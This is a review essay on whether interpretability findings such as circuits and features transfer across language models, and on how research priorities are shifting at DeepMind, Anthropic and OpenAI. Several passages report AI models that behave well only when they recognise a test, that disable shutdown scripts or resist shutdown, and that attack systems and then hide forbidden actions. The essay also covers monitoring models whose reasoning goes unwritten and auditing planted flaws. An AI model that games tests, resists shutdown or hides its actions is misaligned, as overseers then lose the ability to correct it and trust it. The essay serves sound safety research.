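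Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The researchers used path patching to trace how Mamba predicts B at the end of random sequences of the form A B … A. The state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. Replacing it with the state from a sequence that had another token in place of B lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, while replacing any other layer's state lowered it by no more than about 2.

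The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the token after B, the convolution in layer 17 blends A and B.
2. The layer writes the pair into its state.
3. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B from the state.

A transformer does the first step of induction at B, where a previous-token head records that A came just before. Mamba does this step one token later, at the token after B. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at indirect object identification (IOI) in Mamba. They don't know why it occurs, given that Mamba's convolution could combine A and B as soon as B arrives.

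They conclude that transformers and Mamba implement the same induction algorithm. That is fair at a coarse level, because both store a pair of tokens and look it up later. But they store it at different positions, which matters for interventions. Patching the input to Mamba's state at B, where a transformer would store the information, had almost no effect, while patching it one token later lowered the logit of B by 9 to 17.

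*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) also found that, on a task of recalling which items appeared together, Mamba does induction through its short convolutions. Transformers fully solved the task by induction, Mamba came close, and two related designs failed. On a harder version, Mamba could learn a form of induction more like a transformer's once the researchers removed the convolutions. Mamba normally learns a different method, apparently because the convolutions make it available, so a fairly small design choice can change the mechanism a model learns.

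### Similar features in different models

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the two models' features. Individual neurons in Pythia had almost no counterparts in Mamba, so the team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature.

The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. Because SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same model, the researchers repeated the comparison with new SAEs on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81, and with a Pythia model trained from another random seed, which gave 0.76. The average for Mamba was therefore only 0.02 lower than for the retrained Pythia. RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, gave nearly the same results. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so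 a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 would usually have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

The gap of 0.02 may understate the difference between the architectures. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba, compared with 295,000 in the retrained Pythia, and the best match tends to be closer when the pool is larger. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. The average therefore reflects features for particular words and punctuation marks more than the abstract features that researchers most want to carry over.

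Two models could also have different features but arrange them similarly, with "happy" and "sad" in the same relation to each other in both. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this by pairing features that fire on the same tokens and comparing the geometry of the two sets. One of their measures, SVCCA, is based on how closely linear combinations of the two sets can be made to match, with 1 for a perfect match. Features from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B scored up to 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Emotion features in two small Pythia models scored 0.83. A stricter measure, based on whether the same pairs of features are close together or far apart in both models, gave only 0.195 for the Gemma layers that had scored 0.70.

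These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded to punctuation or padding, and pairs whose two features had no word in common among their five strongest tokens. This left 10–30% of the pairs in most comparisons, but only 2–4% with SAEs they had trained on much less text. Each comparison also used models from a single developer, such as two versions of Gemma or two of Llama, partly because the method needs a shared tokenizer. The study therefore tests differences in size, version and fine-tuning, but not differences between developers.

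Similar geometry is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate similarity between transformers and older recurrent networks even when all of them performed near chance. The similarity can't have come from a shared solution, because none of the networks had solved the task.

### Shared circuits in vision models

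Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, 2026) trained a single cross-layer transcoder on two large image classifiers at once, which avoided having to match separately trained features. For a class such as "rabbit", they pruned each model's circuit and kept the features that appeared in both. The shared features, typically a few hundred, achieved 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models.

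Hundreds of other features were active in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. So two models can represent the same concept while only one uses it to recognise a rabbit.

Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model. This is stronger evidence that the models work alike than the overlap is, because training a transcoder on both models encourages it to describe them in common terms even if they work differently. Still, recognising objects in images may allow fewer different algorithms than many language tasks do.

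### Familiar heads with different effects

The results for language models are much less encouraging when researchers compare attention heads by their effects. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the same three models Xu had used to follow induction heads through training. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. For example, candidate name movers were heads that attended more to the right name than to the wrong one at the end of an IOI sentence. Xu then mean-ablated the selected heads and measured how often the model's top prediction was the right name. The table gives the change in percentage points.

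| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top five candidate name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top five candidate S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. Removing the same previous-token heads from Pythia left its accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so the effect in Pythia wasn't just general damage to the model.

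Removing Pythia's candidate name movers slightly improved its accuracy, so Xu classes them as correlates, heads that attend to the answer without causing the model to give it. That conclusion may be too strong, because backup heads may be taking over in Pythia, as they do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Accuracy fell by 33 points when Xu removed the S-inhibition candidates alone, and by 53 points when Xu removed the candidate name movers as well. After the joint removal, the model on average preferred the wrong name.

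The choice of metric also matters. OLMoE's accuracy is low because it often predicts a word that isn't a name, though it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.6% of the time. The 26-point gain may have come from predicting names more often, with no change in how the model chose between them. Removing the S-inhibition candidates barely affected accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

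Some of these results are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, while the original IOI study reported 99.3%. Tigges and colleagues also found that name movers accounted for most of the last step of IOI in Pythia models of this size. They measured heads' effects along particular paths, which may explain part of the difference. A replication would help resolve it.

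Xu studied how models track which person lives in which city. In Pythia, the five heads that looked most relevant were hurting performance, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. Excluding sinks led Xu to heads that did support the task in Pythia, but this approach failed in OLMo, where some of the sinks were part of the circuit. Ablating each head separately was the reliable check.

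Xu tested three models on four tasks and concludes that no two of the 12 combinations depended on the same kind of head to a similar degree. This somewhat overstates the variety, because in the city task previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points respectively. The study also covers only one training run of each model, so a new random seed might change which heads matter most. It still gives a good reason not to infer a head's role in a new model from its attention pattern.

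### Which concepts, and at what depth

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) proposes an account of what carries over between models and what doesn't. The study is based on two code models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and covers 58 Python concepts, such as the "for" loop, and 57 Rust concepts.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many ways and found the set A of neurons that were active in all of them. Other prompts put the same keyword where it had no programming function, such as in a comment, which gave a set B. The share of A that responds to the concept and not just to the word is then

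concept fraction = |A without B| / |A|

If 200 neurons are active for every "for" loop, and 150 of them are also active for "for" in comments, the other 50 give a fraction of 50/200, or 0.25. Wilam calls these sets of neurons circuits, although the method doesn't trace any connections between them.

The two models ranked the concepts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both programming languages, the fraction peaked later in Qwen (around layers 17–19 of 28) than in DeepSeek (around layers 6–7 of 32). For six simple Python keywords, Qwen's sets expanded sharply in layers 2–3, while DeepSeek's stayed nearly empty until layers 10–12 and then grew smoothly. Wilam concludes that different models dedicate neurons to the same concepts, but at different depths and with different organisation.

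This distinction is useful, and it plausibly means that a researcher could reuse a list of concepts from one model but would have to search for the right layers again in the next. The evidence is thin, though. Two models can show that depth sometimes differs, but not how often, and Wilam presents a third model as the next test. The agreement on concepts could also come partly from the prompts, which were the same for both models. Wilam finds the fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is more ambiguous than "import" in any model.

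The difference in depth may be partly an artefact too. Wilam used the same cutoff for both models, counting a neuron as active if its output was above 0.5 or below −0.5, but outputs can be generally larger in one model or layer than in another. DeepSeek's fractions peaked in layers where, at least for those six keywords, hardly any neurons passed this cutoff, so the peak may depend on very few neurons. Linear classifiers, which need no cutoff, could distinguish the concepts from the bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen. Wilam tested the neurons' causal role only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of seven concepts clearly passed, two were marginal and one failed.

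The finding on depth also contrasts with the results for Pythia and Mamba, whose matching features were at similar relative depths despite a larger difference in architecture. Those two models had the same training data and the code models did not, which could explain the contrast. But the two studies also used different methods, and neither can determine the cause.

### Separating architecture, data and training recipe

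Finished models from different developers differ in many ways at once. Qwen and DeepSeek have different architectures, data, training procedures and starting weights, and Wilam acknowledges that the study can't show which of these moved the concepts to other layers. The same problem affects comparisons of Pythia with OLMo and with Qwen2.5, so the concentration of circuits attributed to grouped-query attention in the latter comparison may have another cause. Similarities are also hard to interpret, because two models might share a circuit that any good language model needs, or one that both learned from much the same web pages.

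Researchers can separate these causes by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of about 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, and studied how they represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model, the vectors for these numbers contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which look like a way of tracking the last digit. The patterns also appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so their presence doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about digits.

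A better test was whether a linear classifier could read the last digit from a number's vector. Fu and colleagues scored this with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

where T is the number of possible answers, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With ten possible digits, an accuracy of 87% gives (0.87 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.86. Muon and AdamW in the table are training algorithms, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent alternatives to the transformer, and the LSTM is an older recurrent network.

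| Architecture | Training algorithm | Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Muon | Ordinary | 0.85 |
| Transformer | Muon | Numbers swapped between passages | 0.29 |
| Transformer | Muon | Numbers replaced at random | About 0 |
| Transformer | AdamW | Ordinary | 0.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Muon | Ordinary | 0.78 |
| Mamba-2 | Muon | Ordinary | 0.77 |
| Mamba-2 | AdamW | Ordinary | 0.80 |
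| LSTM | AdamW | Ordinary | About 0 |

Data, architecture and training algorithm all affected the result. The LSTM had failed because it lacked residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a transformer. With them, it learned to separate the digits. In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer mattered too. When numbers were long enough to need several tokens, both training algorithms led to the same structure, but when every number fitted in one token, the structure varied with the algorithm and the random seed.

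The factors also interact. Muon did better than AdamW in the transformer but slightly worse in Mamba-2, so someone who had tested only one architecture would have been wrong about which optimizer did better in the other architecture. Researchers can detect such interactions by training a model for every combination of the factors.

Fu and colleagues studied features, but the same approach would work for circuits. A modest version could train 20 models, with five random seeds for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. All the models would share a tokenizer and be about the same size. Researchers would search for the circuit several times in each model, to measure the noise in the search, and compare the circuits by the effects of intervening on them. Suppose the circuits' similarity is 0.9 between two searches of one model, 0.8 between two seeds, 0.78 between two datasets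 and 0.5 between two architectures. Most of the difference would then come from the architecture.

Using the same training recipe for every model can favor some architectures over others. In *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, the recurrent networks performed much better than the transformer under a single fixed procedure, so the comparison was partly between strong models and a weak one. Tuning the recipe for each architecture, or comparing checkpoints with equal task performance, would be safer.

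Xu proposes a similar but smaller experiment to test a suspicion that mixture-of-experts models in general build on previous-token heads. OLMoE relied most on these heads in three of the four tasks, although on greater-than they scored only 6.0 points, against 4.6 for the next candidates. The experiment could train another mixture-of-experts model on Pythia's data and another ordinary transformer on data like OLMoE's. If only the mixture-of-experts model relied on previous-token heads across tasks, the architecture would be a more likely cause than the data.

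## Whether full reverse-engineering is still the aim

Training dozens of models to isolate one cause makes sense mainly for researchers who want findings that hold for many models. Two well-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely, Google DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in an update of 3 December 2026. Others still want complete explanations, or to build models that are easier to explain. All of these plans assume that something carries over from one model to the next, though not always circuits.

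### A brain scan for AI models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the ambitious aim to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a new model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, train it to correct them, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. His own bet for when the scan would work was longer, at five to ten years.

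He acknowledged that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the share found would be 3% or less. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. As evidence that the work was already useful, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. However, they knew there was a flaw to find, while a developer scanning a new model would not know whether it had one.

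Doctors can read a new patient's MRI because human brains have much the same layout. Amodei's scan would require someone to recognise a deceptive mechanism in a model nobody had studied before. That wouldn't require every model to have identical circuits, but it is much easier if such mechanisms look similar across models.

### Working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field has the wrong aim. They compare neural networks to complex systems such as the weather, which scientists understand through large-scale patterns without tracking every molecule. A model with terabytes of weights may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is false, at least for whole models.

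Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from high-level representations instead. A researcher might record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, find the direction that best separates them, and then monitor or change the model along that direction. This doesn't require stable circuits. A new model will probably represent honesty along a different direction, but the researcher can find it with the same statements. The method assumes that the direction tracks honesty in general rather than a quirk of the statements.

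One reply is that some behaviours of large models do have short explanations, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks researchers can read most of a network's neurons directly. But even if every behaviour had a short explanation, there could be too many behaviours for anyone to understand the whole model.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a more practical reason to look inside models. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the model before release but learned of the problem from users. Goodfire blames this on training and testing methods that gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. This is a good argument for studying internals, but it supports studying high-level representations as much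 as circuits.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team would no longer aim for complete reverse-engineering. It would instead work directly on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence go well, using the simplest method that solves them, even if that method doesn't look inside the model.

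They give several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying in itself, such as signs of scheming and of detecting when they are being tested. Progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. They add that sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away", and that self-repair makes it hard to get clean information from interventions. But they now think the strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact.

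The team worries about generalisation, but the post doesn't list unstable circuits, or comparisons of circuits between models, among the reasons for the change. It comes closest when it warns against treating very small models, such as GPT-2 small, as a good default subject, because researchers may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". In answer to an objection, it also says that much of the field's work "doesn't transfer well".

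The DeepMind team recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. Its main example is work by Anthropic researchers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The team acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

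Proxy tasks also changed the team's view of SAEs, which it had spent much of 2024 improving. It had measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations, but found it hard to tell how useful a somewhat lower error was. Testing specific predictions was more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this proved largely false. SAEs remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or place.

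In another case, the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. So an explanation that involves no circuits can also fail to apply to other models.

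Google DeepMind's researchers largely accept this in their plan. They write that most insights about a model far from future systems are not directly useful, and mainly show which methods work. They still assume that methods will carry over, which is a weaker assumption than stable circuits. A method that works on Sonnet 4.5 could fail on its successors, and the researchers warn of this too, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model thinking "I should lie now" but misses deception that the model never spells out.

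The post calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and proposes judging it by the same practical tests, but doesn't ask everyone to abandon it. Nanda himself seems more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

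### Objections to the pragmatic approach

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the field for letting one approach dominate for years. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite objection. He thinks that asking how research will pay off within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work.

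Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with reaching many of its conclusions earlier, replied that incremental work produces the vast majority of progress and can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

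Ngo's argument depends more on stability than the team's does. Newton's laws were worth the effort because they hold for every falling object. A detailed account of one model's circuits has that kind of value only if part of it also holds for other models, even if that part is just an algorithm or a rule about when circuits form.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post, raises a different objection, which is that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability research with methods that avoid the extra work of studying a model's internals. The post argues that this favours work that scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model, and would prefer researchers to commit to either understanding or practical results. This overstates the conflict, because a proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if researchers think that a single direction controls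 whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can predict that removing it will stop the refusals, and then check. But the objection is fair for tasks that reward only a change in behaviour.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models are thinking at different levels of abstraction. Its two applied priorities are detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models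 think and generalise.

The update opens with reasons that concern current models. Developers can catch some problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but this works less well if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators need to know what the model was thinking when it acted.

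None of this is a claim that circuits proved unstable, so the change of priorities is not evidence for or against their stability. A year earlier, the DeepMind team recommended reading a model's written reasoning before trying anything more complicated, while Lindsey wants better ways to inspect activations because that reasoning may stop being informative. Both positions are consistent with using the simplest method that works, but reading the written reasoning may be working less well.

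The team kept decomposing models while its priorities were shifting. Anthropic's May *Circuits Updates* (2026) included research on predicting whether a feature will steer behaviour from its connections to later parts of the model, and the June edition described a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE). In November, researchers at the company were also examining individual neurons as an alternative to SAE features.

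The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions into one linear map per layer. Some positions add a lot of noise, so an improved version, in Anthropic's October edition, groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A researcher can use such a lens to see that a model represents Texas without tracing the circuit that produced that representation. Researchers have to compute the lens again for each model, but it doesn't depend on two models producing the representation in the same way.

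### Training models to have readable circuits

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the opposite approach and changed the models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the parts it needed for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses an attention head to copy that information to the end of the string.

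Many of the parts in these circuits correspond to ordinary concepts, and the connections between them are few enough to follow by hand. But a model with fewer non-zero weights is less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

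If developers deployed sparse models, they would not need circuits to be stable across models, because they could read each new model directly. But if they used a sparse model only to learn about an ordinary one, their findings would still have to transfer between models, which requires the two to work in the same way. Gao and colleagues have early results on linking sparse models to existing ordinary ones. Sparse training might also leave fewer alternative circuits for a task, but two training runs could still produce different ones.

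### A theory of why mechanisms form

A theory of training might predict which mechanisms will recur across models, so researchers wouldn't have to check each one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". Its authors include Eric Michaud, who co-developed the quantization model of how networks acquire skills. They want learning mechanics to play the role of physics in the study of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability to play the role of biology.

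They are optimistic because nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. What makes a theory difficult is the complexity of how these ingredients interact. The paper points to five signs of progress:

- simple networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limiting cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that simplify the mathematics
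- simple empirical laws, such as those relating a model's loss to its size
- a better understanding of training settings such as the learning rate
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks

Developers can already tune some training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one, because they have a theory of how to adjust those settings for the difference in width. Circuit researchers have no comparable rule for converting a small model's circuit into a large model's, but a similar theory could provide one.

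Learning mechanics may not provide one. It is mainly meant to describe coarse averages, so, like the quantization model, it might predict when models learn a skill but not which heads will carry it out. The paper also puts accurate average-case predictions ahead of worst-case guarantees, whereas safety researchers often worry about rare failures. According to the paper, the theory will probably break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, which include many of the networks whose circuits researchers understand best.

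For circuits, the approach assumes that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule largely determine which mechanisms form. Where the random seed determines the outcome, as it does for the frequencies a network uses for modular addition, a theory could at best give the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

### Finding the circuits again in every model

If neither theory nor experience shows that circuits carry over, researchers will have to search each model separately. AI agents make this more realistic than it was when Olah and colleagues studied neurons by hand. Google DeepMind's team lists agents' ability to carry out some investigations among the field's successes, and Tigges and colleagues used agents to write their descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model.

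A complete search would still take a long time. If a model has two million circuits, in line with Amodei's guess of "millions", and an agent needs an hour for each, a thousand agents working around the clock would finish in about 12 weeks. Running every search ten times to measure the noise would take more than two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. More agents would shorten this, but nobody could check the results by hand. Automation also doesn't help choose between several circuits that all pass the tests, and may just find more of them.

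Some tools, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, take a lot of compute to train for each model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoided this training by using a model's own neurons, which require no extra training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

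Unstable circuits matter least when researchers are investigating a single model. To learn why a model attacked a real computer system, they need to find the cause in that model, and it doesn't matter whether another model has the same circuit. They do need the exact version that misbehaved, since later training may have changed the heads or neurons involved.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is also feasible, because it requires stability only within one line of training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, which agrees with what Prakash and colleagues found for attention heads. The comparison helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. It also suggested that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap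 tested for "unlearning" hazardous knowledge hide it without removing it, much like the wrappers Jain and colleagues described.

Monitoring a deployed model also remains possible if developers tie each monitor to a particular version of the model. They can reuse the examples they built the monitor from, but have to refit and retest it after every major update. A catalogue of known circuits would still be somewhat useful as a list of things to look for. An agent that knows about induction heads and name movers can test for them in a new model before searching more widely, as long as it checks what they do in that model and doesn't rely on their attention patterns.

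Reverse-engineering could help predict the behaviour of future models, which repeated searches can't do because agents can't search a model that doesn't exist yet. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that it might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models not yet built, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists this among the field's original motivations. Such predictions have to come from mechanisms that recur or from a theory of how mechanisms form.

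It is also hard to show that a model is free of flaws such as deception. Failing to find deceptive circuits would be good evidence that a model wasn't deceptive if deception always used the same few circuits. But if each model can have its own, a failed search might only mean that the agents didn't recognise the circuits. Developers can estimate how often this happens by planting flaws in test models and counting how many a search finds, but the estimate will hold for a new model only if its flaws are about as easy to recognise as the planted ones.
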